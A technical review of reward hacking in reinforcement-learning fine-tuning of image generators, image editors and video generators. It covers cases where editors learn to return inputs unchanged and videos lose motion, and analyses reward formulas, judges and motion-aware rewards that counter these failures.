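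After training on all three rewards, the generator's subject similarity rose from 0.559 to 0.673, its match to the prompt from 0.712 to 0.783 and its aesthetic score from 0.794 to 1.124. These gains show that similarity and prompt-following can improve together, but the benchmark measures all three qualities with the same models that supplied the rewards, so a generator that had learned to exploit those models would also score higher. Five people who ranked outputs from four systems placed this one first on all three qualities, which is some independent support, though nobody asked them about copying.

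In the benchmark's "Action" cases, the prompt gives each animal something different to do, such as running or sitting, so a copied pose is likely to be wrong. The trained generator's subject similarity was highest in these cases, at 0.741, compared with 0.628 for OmniGen2. But it matched the prompt less well, scoring 0.739 compared with OmniGen2's 0.895. Reward training had improved the match to these prompts by only 0.03, compared with 0.16 for prompts about where to place the subjects. The gains may differ because a generator can easily move a copied dog to the left of the picture but has to draw a new dog to show it running, although the study doesn't test this explanation.

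### Directing the generator's attention

*CRAFT* (Park, Lee et al., 2026) also combines several rewards, but some act inside the network. When the generator draws a dog, its attention layers determine which parts of the reference photo supply the information. CRAFT rewards attention that falls on the dog and not on the sofa behind it, and checks that the words "the dog" and the reference photo both lead to the same area of the new picture. A DINOv2 similarity reward then scores only that area. CRAFT also rewards prompt match and aesthetic quality, and penalises departures from the base model's velocity.

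Park and colleagues tested the parts separately on FLUX.2-klein, an open generator with 9 billion parameters. For pictures with one subject, the results were:

| Version | Face similarity (×100) | Match to prompt | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.29 | 97.22 | 59.76 |
| Attention rewards only | 70.63 | 97.22 | 61.94 |
| Similarity reward only | 73.27 | 96.67 | 61.96 |
| All rewards | 84.22 | 96.81 | 61.24 |

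The match to the prompt barely changed despite a large rise in face similarity. This looks better than the results of *ID-Aligner*, but the prompt score comes from a model that answers questions about what the picture contains. An image that copies the exact expression from a woman's portrait can still score well if it shows her holding the right cup in the right café. The match to the prompt changed more when Park and colleagues applied CRAFT to UNO, a weaker generator. It fell from 89.7 to 85.5, while face similarity for single subjects rose from 47.9 to 74.4.

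They also varied the weight of the similarity reward while keeping everything else fixed.

| Similarity weight | Faces, one subject | Faces, several subjects | Aesthetics, one subject | Aesthetics, several subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.33 | 57.61 | 61.90 | 59.21 | 75.57 |
| 1 | 84.22 | 61.16 | 61.24 | 58.16 | 76.47 |
| 2 | 88.95 | 68.83 | 58.25 | 55.91 | 77.02 |

Each increase in the weight made the faces more similar and the pictures less attractive. The overall score still rose, reaching its highest value at a weight of 2, because it is an average that includes face similarity, and the last gain in similarity more than offset the loss in attractiveness. Park and colleagues chose a weight of 1 instead, to keep the qualities in balance.

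A face similarity of 84 is well above both averages for real pairs of photos, 52 and 68 on the same scale. This is a reason to suspect copying but doesn't prove it, because the benchmark's portraits are computer-generated and may be easier to match. Because the portraits are generated, there is also no second real photo of each person from which to calculate a copy-paste score. The best evidence against severe copying is a study in which 119 people compared CRAFT with UMO, XVerse and MOSAIC. They chose CRAFT's pictures as the best match to the prompt 63% of the time and to the subjects 55% of the time.

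In scenes with several subjects, MOSAIC scored 69.9 for face similarity and CRAFT scored 61.2. Park and colleagues suspect that part of MOSAIC's lead came from copying the reference photos. In their example, the prompt asks for three men chatting, and MOSAIC keeps the tight framing of the portraits, so the faces look oddly cropped in a full-length group picture. But CRAFT reached 68.8 in such scenes with a similarity weight of 2, and Park and colleagues do not report whether that version also copied the photos.

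## Image editors that return the input unchanged

A person who asks an image editor to change part of a picture also wants the rest left alone. *DARS* (2026) gives the example of a row of hexagons containing the prime numbers 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The editor should write 19 in the last hexagon and keep the other numbers, the spacing and the white background unchanged.

Researchers often score image edits separately for execution, which measures whether the requested change was made, and consistency, which measures whether everything else stayed the same. Consistency is a similarity reward that compares the output with the source picture but should ignore whatever the user asked to change. An editor that returns its input has made no unwanted changes, so it can get full marks for consistency without making the requested one.

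### Adding the two scores

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated a severe case of this in March 2026. They started from Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an open editor that already handled most requests well. Their judge, FIRM-Edit-8B, is a vision-language model fine-tuned to give each edit one mark from 1 to 5 for execution and another for consistency. They rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1. The judge's instructions for the consistency mark are to check only for changes that the user didn't request and to ignore whether the edit succeeded. Each training run lasted 150 steps, with 16 attempts at every editing instruction.

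The first reward was a plain average:

$$R = 0.5 \cdot \text{Execution} + 0.5 \cdot \text{Consistency}$$

The editor learned to output pictures nearly identical to its input. Raising the weight on execution to 0.6 helped only partly, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the sum with a product:

$$R = \text{Execution} \times (0.6 + 0.4 \cdot \text{Consistency})$$

They tested the results on two benchmarks. On GEdit-Bench, a vision-language model gives each edit two scores out of 10, one for following the instruction without changing too much and one for picture quality.

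| Reward | Instruction score | Picture quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| Sum, 0.6 execution and 0.4 consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Product | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

With equal weights, training almost destroyed the editor's ability to edit, but picture quality rose. The quality score depends only on the output, and an untouched photo has none of the smears or wrong shadows that editing can leave. A developer who watched only consistency and picture quality would have thought the training was going well.

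The averages also give a rough idea of how often the editor still worked. GEdit-Bench's overall score for each picture is the square root of the product of its two marks, so a picture with 0 for the instruction gets 0 overall. Averages of 0.94 for the instruction and 1.06 overall are what we would expect if about one edit in seven still succeeded and the rest scored 0.

Picture quality stays high when an editor copies its input, which distinguishes copying from other kinds of collapse. In another run, Zhao and colleagues used a general-purpose vision-language model as the judge and took the reward directly from its output probabilities. The overall score fell to 4.06 and picture quality fell to 5.05, so that editor was damaging its pictures and not just returning them.

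The cause of the poor result with the 0.6 and 0.4 weights is less clear. The main text of the paper attributes it to a milder form of the same copying, while an appendix says the editor relied too little on the source picture. The instruction score can't distinguish between these explanations, because it falls both when an editor changes too little and when it changes too much.

### Why an editor would settle for copying

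A small table shows how the three rewards treat different outputs. The execution and consistency scores are invented.

| Output | Execution | Consistency | Equal weights | 0.6 and 0.4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Clumsy attempt | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Half the edit, nothing else disturbed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Full edit, everything else ruined | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
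| Perfect edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, returning the input unchanged scores 0.05 higher than a clumsy edit. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the clumsy edit scores 0.06 higher, and multiplying the scores instead increases its lead to 0.38.

All three rewards give the perfect edit the highest score. With FaceSim, by contrast, a copy of the reference photo gets the highest possible score even if the user wanted a new expression. With these three, copying is an easy way to get a middling reward. An editor that has started copying can still get stuck, because its first attempts at a real edit will probably be clumsy, and the sum scores them below a copy.

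This doesn't explain why a good editor began returning its input unchanged. Before training, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 carried out most edits well, so its average reward was probably above the 0.5 that a copy earns. Zhao and colleagues report that the reward rose steadily only in the run that multiplied the scores. The collapse under equal weights may therefore have raised the consistency score with little or no increase in the total reward. If so, the training procedure contributed to the collapse along with the reward.

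Training compares the 16 attempts at an instruction with one another, which may explain why the editor learns to return the input unchanged. If all 16 turn a red car blue well enough to get the same mark for execution, they differ only in consistency, and the attempt that changed the picture least gets the best grade. Training then favours lighter and lighter edits. By the time some of them are too faint to count, the editor may rarely produce a successful edit for training to reinforce, and among failed attempts the unchanged picture scores highest. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they say that training raised consistency much more easily than execution, which fits it.

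### What multiplication changes

Under the equal-weight sum, raising consistency by 0.1 always adds 0.05 to the reward. Under the product, it adds 0.04 times the execution score, which is 0.04 for a fully executed edit and zero for an unchanged picture. The editor can therefore gain from preserving the source only if it makes some of the requested change. Zhao and colleagues later adapted the same formula to stop their text-to-image generator from drawing silhouettes.

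The product also has drawbacks. If all 16 attempts at a difficult instruction get 0 for execution, their rewards are all 0 and the editor learns nothing from them. The formula also sometimes favours edits that damage the rest of the image. In the table, a full edit that ruins everything else earns 0.60, more than the 0.50 for half an edit that disturbs nothing. A user who wants a stain removed from a family photo would surely prefer a half-removed stain to a clean photo in which the people look different.

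Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, had already used a multiplicative reward for editing. Their judge gives one score for semantic consistency, which covers both carrying out the instruction and leaving the rest alone, and another for perceptual quality. The reward is the geometric mean:

$$R = \sqrt{S_{\text{semantic}} \cdot S_{\text{quality}}}$$

Here too, a semantic score of 0 cancels the reward. As some further protection, the judge is told that the two pictures may look identical because the edit failed, and that it should give full marks for restraint only to a "minimal edited yet effective version" of the original. FIRM's consistency instructions have no such condition.

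Luo and colleagues trained OmniGen2 on this reward, and its overall GEdit-Bench score rose from 6.28 to 6.68. On a separate benchmark, EmuEdit, the outputs became more similar to the source pictures (DINO similarity rose from 0.822 to 0.870) and matched the text about as well as before (0.310 compared with 0.309). The increase in similarity probably came from less damage to the pictures rather than less editing, because the semantic score on GEdit-Bench also rose, from 6.72 to 7.20. The GEdit-Bench evidence isn't fully independent, because it uses nearly the same marking scheme as the reward.

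A reward that drops to 0 when the judge sees no change can also penalize real edits that are too subtle for the judge to detect. In one failure that Luo and colleagues report, an editor instructed to make a man handsome smoothed his skin slightly. The judge found "no visible difference" and gave a semantic score of 0 out of 25, so the reward was 0 even though the quality score was 20 out of 25. Training on many such scores could lead an editor to exaggerate its changes.

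### The same shortcut in product photos

Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) observed copying with a quite different reward in *ProductConsistency*. They wanted an editor that could place a product in a new advertising scene, such as a bottle on a bathroom shelf, without misspelling its label or altering its shape. For one of the rewards they tried, they cut the product out of the source and output pictures and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two cut-outs. The background doesn't affect this score, so the editor should have been free to change it.

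It reproduced the input picture anyway. The table compares this reward with the base model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, and with Khanna and colleagues' proposed reward, which compares captions. GPT-5.1 gave the last four scores, and its aesthetics score also covers whether the picture follows the instruction.

| Version | Similarity of product (DINO) | Product consistency | Text fidelity | Aesthetics | Overall |
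|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.708 | 8.46 | 7.60 | 8.25 | 8.10 |
| Trained on product similarity | 0.880 | 9.09 | 9.21 | 5.39 | 7.90 |
| Trained on caption similarity | 0.799 | 8.89 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.71 |

The editor that copied its input scored best on every measure of preservation, and only its aesthetics mark revealed the copying. Its overall score fell by just 0.2 because that score averages three marks, and copying raises two of them. On GEdit-Bench, where failing to follow the instruction cancels the quality score, FIRM's copying editor lost more than 6 points. Adding scores together can therefore hide copying in a benchmark as well as encourage it in training.

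The proposed reward is the similarity between two descriptions of the product, one that a vision-language model writes from the output and the one Khanna and colleagues used to generate the source picture. A separate reward checks the spelling on the label. A description such as "a green bottle of mint shampoo with a white cap" fits the bottle in any light and from most angles, so a copy scores little higher than a good new picture. The description reward doesn't measure whether the editor changed the scene. It seems to have worked because it didn't push the editor towards copying, and the base model could already follow instructions.

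*Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) presents Lever-Edit, a method in which a captioning model describes what the finished picture should contain and an ordinary text-to-image reward scores the output against that description. The reward doesn't compare the output with the source, so it gives no credit for leaving the picture unchanged. But it also doesn't penalize changes to details missing from the description, so the description has to mention whatever should stay the same.

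*UniRL-Zero* (2025) has an editor carry out an instruction and then reverse it, for example by adding a forest background and then removing it. It rewards similarity between the final picture and the original. An editor that ignored both instructions would get a perfect score, so this kind of reward needs another score for the edit itself.

### A sum that did not lead to copying

Adding the scores doesn't always lead an editor to return its input unchanged. In *Edit-R2*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, an open model, to make three edits in a row. Their reward gives equal weight to following the current instruction, respecting earlier ones, and staying consistent with the original picture. The first two scores are either 0 or 1, and the third ranges from 0 to 1.

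On the first edit, the success rate for instructions rose from 51.4% to 54.8%, and consistency fell from 89.1 to 88.6 on a scale of 100. On the second edit, success rose from 42.1% to 60.8%, and consistency fell from 85.3 to 84.3. If the editor had learned to copy its input, success would have fallen and consistency would have risen.

The reward weights may explain part of the difference. An unchanged picture that fails both yes-or-no tests earns 0.33, compared with 0.50 under FIRM's first reward. Ye and colleagues also end a session when the reward drops below 0.5 and leave the failed attempt out of training. But a version without this rule didn't collapse either, with 54.5% success and a consistency of 88.8 on the first edit. Ye and colleagues used a KL penalty too, which they say prevents reward hacking. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, and the two studies started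 from different editors.

*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large developer trained an image editor with both a reward for following the instruction and a similarity reward for keeping faces recognisable. The editor's rating on an image-editing leaderboard rose by 93 points, to 1349, which would be hard to achieve by returning pictures unchanged.

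### Rewards that miss unwanted changes

The opposite problem is a consistency score that misses unwanted changes. If the user asks for a blue car and the editor also alters the face of a person on the pavement, the judge has to detect a small change outside the part of the image the user asked to edit.

Model judges are worse at assessing whether an edit preserved the rest of the image than whether it made the requested change. On a benchmark by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with people on which of two edits followed the instruction better in 78% of comparisons, but on which preserved the source better in only 67%. People also overlook unrequested changes. When experts ranked edits for consistency alone, their rankings matched exactly 83% of the time, while rankings by pairs of experts who discussed what they saw matched 95% of the time.

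*PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge specifically to notice unwanted changes. During training, copies of the judge receive matching close-ups of the source and the edit, and the judge learns to reach similar conclusions from the full pictures alone. On the consistency part of the same benchmark, the larger version matched people's preference 84.7% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the model it was built from, 82.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 53.7% for FIRM's judge. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to FIRM, because Li and colleagues count a tie as an error unless people also considered the edits equal. FIRM's five-point scale must often produce ties, while their own judge uses a scale from 0 to 25.

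They then trained Qwen-Image-2.1 using several judges as rewards, and used GPT-6.1 Sol to score the results for unwanted changes. Higher scores mean fewer unwanted changes.

| Reward model | GEdit-Bench v1 (out of 10) | GEdit-Bench v2 (out of 10) | KRIS-Bench (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.86 | 8.83 | 3.67 |
| FIRM's judge | 8.75 | 8.61 | 3.41 |
| EditScore, 7B | 8.93 | 8.92 | 3.62 |
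| PreserveReward, 27B | 8.99 | 9.02 | 4.07 |

Training with FIRM's judge slightly lowered the editor's scores for preserving what should have stayed the same, while training with PreserveReward raised them on all three benchmarks. But the scores measure only preservation, so an editor that returned every picture unchanged would beat every version in the table. Li and colleagues show sample pictures in which the requested edits are present, but they give no score for how often the editor followed its instructions. Scores of about 9 out of 10 make wholesale copying unlikely, since unchanged pictures should score close to 10, but they don't rule out that the editor improved partly by changing less.

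## Videos that lose their motion

Reward training can teach a video editor to return its source clip unchanged, but it can also teach the editor to remove the clip's motion. For example, when asked to give a walking woman a red coat, the editor may add the coat but leave her standing almost still, so the output resembles the source less than it should. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, call this motion collapse when training sacrifices movement for a higher reward.

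An image-to-video generator that repeats its first frame throughout the video both loses motion and copies its input. Text-to-video generators also lose motion, even though they have no reference to copy. The incentive to reduce motion comes from rewards that compare each frame with its neighbours or score each frame as a separate picture.

### Why a still video can score well

Developers use smoothness rewards to catch flicker and objects that change shape. One common score averages the cosine similarity between the DINO embeddings of neighbouring frames, so a frozen clip gets exactly 1. Another estimates the optical flow, meaning how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next, then shifts the pixels of one frame by that amount and measures how much the result differs from the next frame. A frozen clip has an error of almost 0. Good footage scores worse on both because movement reveals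 things that the previous frame didn't contain, such as an ear when a woman turns her head.

Rewards for frame quality don't compare frames at all, but they can favour stillness too. If $q(x_t)$ is the quality of frame $t$ and the reward is the average over $T$ frames, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t) \;\le\; \max_t\, q(x_t)$$

The right-hand side is the reward for a clip that only repeats its best frame. Freezing a video on that frame never lowers the reward, and raises it whenever the frames differ in quality. They usually do, because generators often blur or deform moving things.

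Scoring each frame against the prompt also discourages motion. If the prompt says that a dog jumps into a pool, a good video starts with the dog standing at the edge, and those early frames match the prompt poorly. A video that holds a still image of the dog in mid-air scores higher because every frame matches well. In *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, the Meituan LongCat team (2025) addressed this by counting only the best-scoring 30% of frames when comparing videos with their captions.

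### Clips with repeated frames

To find out how existing rewards score stillness, Li and colleagues took 120 videos edited by eight models from VE-Bench, a benchmark with human ratings. They made three versions of each video, all of the same length. One shows every second frame twice, another shows every fourth frame four times, and the last repeats the first frame throughout.

Their main test was of a composite reward for instruction following, source preservation and agreement between frames. It gave its highest score to one of the three altered versions in 97% of cases, compared with the 75% expected from choosing among the four clips at random. The preference was clearer in direct comparisons, where the composite scored the original above the frozen version in 1% of cases and above the version with doubled frames in 6%. Without the term for agreement between frames, the 97% fell to 62%.

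The table shows average scores for several of the other rewards tested. VideoReward and VideoScore are reward models trained on human judgements of videos.

| Score | Original | Frames doubled | Frames quadrupled | Frozen | Altered version scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO similarity of neighbouring frames | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Optical-flow error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 | 100% |
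| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, match to prompt | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoScore, overall | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |

Still clips got the highest scores for motion quality. Perhaps the people who rated the training videos marked down jerky or distorted movement, which a still clip doesn't have. The two overall scores favoured an altered version about as often as expected by chance, so they seem insensitive to the change rather than biased towards it.

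Doubling frames raises a smoothness score even though the result stutters. Half of the neighbouring pairs become identical, and the other half are two original frames apart. The average similarity therefore rises if frames two apart are less than twice as dissimilar as adjacent ones. The DINO scores imply dissimilarities of about 0.16 for frames two apart and 0.13 for adjacent frames, which easily meets this condition.

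A general-purpose judge did better, but only on frozen clips. Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, a vision-language model from Anthropic, to score edits made by the model UniVideo on a scale from 1 to 7. The originals averaged 5.29, the versions with doubled frames 5.38 and those with quadrupled frames 5.29. The frozen clips scored clearly lower, at 3.71.

People, however, preferred the original edit. In a study with 25 participants and 500 votes, it won 96% of votes against doubled frames, 98% against quadrupled frames, and 100% against clips with fabricated movement, which animate the edit's first frame with the motion of an unrelated video. These percentages exclude votes for "about the same".

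The votes show that the rewards fail to measure something people care about, but that may be stuttering rather than a loss of movement. When frames repeat, a walking woman still covers the same distance in the same time, but in fewer, larger jumps. Nobody voted on clips that moved smoothly but less, which are closer to what we would expect from a generator trained for smoothness. The composite reward also does poorly on such clips. When Li and colleagues slowed the edits to a fifth of their speed and blended neighbouring frames, the composite scored the original higher in only 34% of cases.

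### What happened in training

A reward that misranks altered clips does harm only if training can produce similar clips. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned UniVideo on the composite reward, using the version of DRaFT that backpropagates through only the last generation step. Movement, measured by optical flow, fell by 28% across all test videos and by 61% among those that had moved noticeably before training, while the score for matching the instruction rose.

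The 61% figure probably comes from only six videos. Li and colleagues report that their motion-aware reward kept more movement than the composite in every video of this group, with a p-value of 0.016, which is the probability of getting six heads in six coin tosses.

They also kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted the starting noise of a single video. Movement fell by 55%. But in that phase they had capped the parts of the reward that concern appearance, so only agreement between frames could still improve. The experiment shows that removing movement can raise the score, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would remove it.

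Best-of-N selection, which generates several videos and keeps the one with the highest score, caused no comparable loss of motion. The candidates were ordinary outputs of the editor, and none was as still as the altered clips. A larger or more varied set might have included a frozen video, but fine-tuning through the gradient can lead to one without sampling it first.

A second generator, CogVideoX-2b, gave a more surprising result. The table shows how movement changed after fine-tuning on each reward. The UniVideo column covers only videos that moved noticeably before training, and the CogVideoX-2b column covers eight videos.

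| Reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore, temporal consistency | −21% | −42% |
| Optical flow | −35% | −88% |
| Motion-aware reward | +1% | +9% |

The composite reward that had reduced movement in UniVideo increased it in CogVideoX-2b. Li and colleagues don't explain why, but the composite also includes terms for the instruction and the source, which may have mattered more in CogVideoX-2b. Testing a reward on altered clips can reveal its weaknesses, but not whether a particular generator will exploit them.

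### Adding movement to the reward model

The motion-aware reward starts from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which Li and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 7,700 edits rated by people. In their first test, a linear classifier using the model's internal features could tell original edits from frozen ones 96% of the time. Its accuracy was only 53% for doubled or quadrupled frames, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning the model to prefer the originals did not help it detect doubled frames.

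They therefore gave the model a second input, the difference between neighbouring frames:

$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1} - x_t)$$

The function tanh limits the effect of very large differences. When a frame repeats, $\Delta_t$ is zero everywhere, which is easy to detect.

The model is trained with the same kind of pairwise loss as ImageReward to score the original edit above its altered versions. A model trained on these pairs alone could learn to give higher scores whenever frames change more. To prevent this, Li and colleagues added clips in which they shifted every frame at random by up to 6 pixels and rotated it by up to 2 degrees. These clips change a lot between frames, but the movement makes no sense. A third part of the loss keeps the new scores correlated with the original model's scores on unaltered edits, to preserve what it had learned about other aspects of quality.

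Removing these parts one at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version | Original preferred to doubled frames | Original preferred to jitter | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without jittered clips | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the link to the original model | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

On VE-Bench, the full reward scored the original highest in every case. It also scored the original higher in 91–100% of comparisons with three kinds of alteration that were not in its training data, including the fivefold slowdown. It was less reliable on movement taken from another video, where it matched the majority vote 77% of the time.

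The composite reward almost always preferred an altered clip, yet the last column shows that its correlation with the human ratings was 0.55, nearly the same as the motion-aware reward's. A developer who checked the two rewards only against ratings of ordinary edits would have had little reason to choose between them. Those ratings didn't simply follow the amount of movement, since their correlation with it was −0.09.

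As the earlier table shows, fine-tuning on the motion-aware reward kept movement near its starting level in both generators. It is less clear what the training improved. In UniVideo, the score for matching the instruction did not change, whereas the composite had raised it by 0.05, and Li and colleagues report no other gain in quality. Movement would also stay near its starting level if the training had barely changed the generator.

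The reward is also too high for some clips with doubled frames, which score up to 0.98, although their originals score higher. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoliReward* that generators converge on such isolated high scores, so longer training could lead a generator to them unless developers retrain the reward model along the way.

### A high total with almost no movement

Wan2.1, a text-to-video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, lost the most motion. Choi and colleagues trained it with their velocity-matching method on three mixtures of rewards. The first used VideoAlign's scores for prompt matching, motion quality and visual quality. The second replaced the visual quality score with HPSv3, which scores the frames as pictures. The third added a direct reward for movement.

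| Training reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign with HPSv3 | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| VideoAlign with HPSv3 and movement | 75.00 | 84.13 |

The dynamic degree is the percentage of test clips that VBench classifies as moving. All four figures are multiples of 1/72, so they probably come from 72 clips. If so, 39 clips moved before training and only 2 did after training on the VideoAlign scores.

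All three mixtures included a reward for motion quality, but this reward may have helped to remove motion. VideoAlign's scores come from VideoReward, the model whose motion-quality score rose when Li and colleagues froze their clips.

With the second mixture, VBench's overall score rose by more than 4 points while the number of moving clips fell from 39 to 4, so anyone who read only the total would have thought the mixture was a success. Judging by the separate scores that Choi and colleagues list, dynamic degree makes up about 6% of the overall score, so losing nearly all movement lowers the total by about 3 points. Prettier frames can easily make up for that. A still video can also easily do well on several other parts of the total, such as smoothness and lack of flicker. When the third mixture brought movement back, the generator's flicker score was 97.3, slightly worse than the base model's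 99.0.

The gains in the last row are smaller when the base model is sampled with classifier-free guidance, as it normally is. This technique strengthens the effect of the prompt at each generation step. The base figures in the table are for sampling without it. With guidance, the base model had a dynamic degree of 65.28 and an overall score of 83.10.

The reward for movement looks at eight pairs of neighbouring frames. For each pair $k$, it takes the fastest 5% of pixels and calculates their average speed $m_k$, in pixels per frame:

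$$R = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} \min\!\left(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\, 1\right)$$

For the videos in this experiment, the threshold $\tau$ is 11.25 pixels. Faster motion earns no extra reward, so the reward doesn't push the generator to make a running dog run ever faster. A shaking camera would also earn the full reward. VBench's dynamic degree uses nearly the same measurement and the same threshold. The score of 75 therefore shows that the generator learned to produce the motion that the reward measures, but people would have to judge whether the movement looks natural.

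For the image-to-video generator SkyReels, Choi and colleagues used a stricter version. It subtracts the speed of the median pixel, which cancels much of the camera's movement. The reward is highest at 5 pixels per frame and drops to zero at 8.

This version did not always preserve movement. In the main experiment, the velocity-matching method raised the dynamic degree from 64.63 to 72.36. Two related methods used the same mixture of rewards, but DiffusionNFT ended at 47.56 and RAM at 51.22. When Choi and colleagues trained SkyReels at its full resolution, their own method reached 49.19, above the base model's 38.62 with guidance but below its 54.10 without guidance. Rewarding movement evidently helps, but the outcome also depends on the training method and the generator.

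### Choosing which frames to score

LongCat-Video, a 13.6-billion-parameter generator from Meituan, also tended to produce static videos when trained with HPSv3 as its only reward. Its developers describe this as reward hacking and counter it by adding rewards for motion quality and for matching the text.

Choi and colleagues found that adding VideoAlign's motion-quality score to HPSv3 was not enough. The LongCat team retrained that score on their own labelled videos and converted all the videos to greyscale so that colour could not influence it. This may be why it worked better for them, but they show sample frames rather than measurements of movement, so it is hard to tell how much better.

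A simpler approach is to score fewer frames. *Reward-Forcing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator that produces a video in consecutive chunks, using ImageReward on only the last frame to improve the picture. Scoring randomly chosen frames instead lowered the measure of motion by more than 10 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of motion to ImageReward scoring one frame at a time, with no information about movement. If any frame may be scored, the generator has to make every frame a good picture of the prompt, and the easiest way is to make them all alike. If only the last frame is scored, the earlier ones can differ from it. They report the result in a few sentences without a table, and they tested only one reward on one kind of generator.

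They also noticed that movement decreased during distillation, in which a fast generator learns to imitate a slower one, so rewards are not the only cause of still videos.

### Balancing movement against other rewards

A reward for movement can be given too little weight or too much, and *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows examples of both mistakes. Training for a closer match to the text reduced movement. Pushing movement too early or too hard can produce flicker and a shaking camera, which count as motion but look bad.

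Their method, TaRoS, adjusts the weights during training. For each prompt, it calculates how useful each reward is for comparing the group of videos. A reward gains weight when the group's average score passes a set level and when the scores still differ between videos. If all the videos get nearly the same score for visual quality, for example, the model can learn little more from that reward, so its weight falls.

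In one study, 65 participants judged the movement in TaRoS videos better than the base model's in 48% of comparisons and worse in 19%. This is good evidence that reward training doesn't have to damage movement. There is less evidence that the changing weights preserved it. Choi and colleagues report a dynamic degree of 57.67 for TaRoS trained on VideoAlign scores, and 58.33 for DanceGRPO, which used the same scores with fixed weights.

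Those two figures also complicate the explanation for why Wan2.1's videos stopped moving. DanceGRPO and TaRoS trained the same generator on VideoAlign scores, but neither result was close to the 2.78 that Choi and colleagues observed. One possible reason is that DanceGRPO optimised only weakly, raising the motion-quality score from 0.291 to 0.302 while visual quality fell slightly. A flawed reward may do little damage until training optimises it strongly enough, as with the similarity rewards for faces. Another possible reason is that DanceGRPO and TaRoS both used guidance when they sampled their test videos.

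### Better pictures and more movement

A video can have both sharp, attractive frames and movement. Many people make videos in two stages, in which an image generator draws a starting picture and a video generator animates it. In *Golden Anchor for Video Generation*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2026) improved both the frames and the movement by training only the image generator.

For each prompt, the image generator drew four pictures, and the video generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 turned each one into a clip. VideoReward gave each clip an overall score. When two clips' scores differed by enough, the picture behind the higher-scoring clip became the preferred example for DPO. For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained another version of the image generator on scores of the pictures themselves.

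They tested the new starting pictures with HunyuanVideo-1.5 and three video generators that were not used in the training. The table shows the dynamic degree as a percentage.

| Video generator | Original image generator | Trained on picture scores | Trained on video scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 82.4 | 79.2 | 87.0 |
| LTX-Video | 55.1 | 52.8 | 63.9 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 77.3 |
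| Kling v3 Pro | 68.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 |

Training on video scores increased movement in all four generators and raised VBench's measure of image quality by 8–10%. Training on picture scores improved image quality more, by 11–13%, but reduced movement in two of the generators. The large jump for Kling is the least certain result, because it comes from 50 prompts with one video each.

Detail in the starting picture may explain some of the difference. Across 49,416 videos, pictures that scored higher for structure and texture tended to lead to videos that scored lower for motion quality. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine detail in the starting picture can make a video generator stay close to that picture.

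VideoReward worked here, despite doing badly with repeated frames, because the image generator could change only the starting picture. It had no direct way to freeze the video, so the reward's bias toward still clips was much harder to exploit.

In one case, the experiment still raised the reward while reducing movement. Xu and colleagues normally attach an extra set of weights during training to help a fast image generator keep its original behaviour, then remove it afterwards. Without these weights, the VideoReward score of the HunyuanVideo-1.5 clips rose by 0.289 instead of 0.145, but their dynamic degree fell from 82.4 to 80.6.

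## Whether constraining the training prevents reward hacking

Developers who need to train the video generator itself must protect its motion in other ways. Some change what the reward measures, for example by multiplying scores or adding a reward for motion. Others keep the same goal and either limit how much training can change the generator or make the reward model harder to exploit. The usual limit is a KL penalty, and researchers disagree about what it achieves.

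### Whether the KL penalty prevents hacking or delays it

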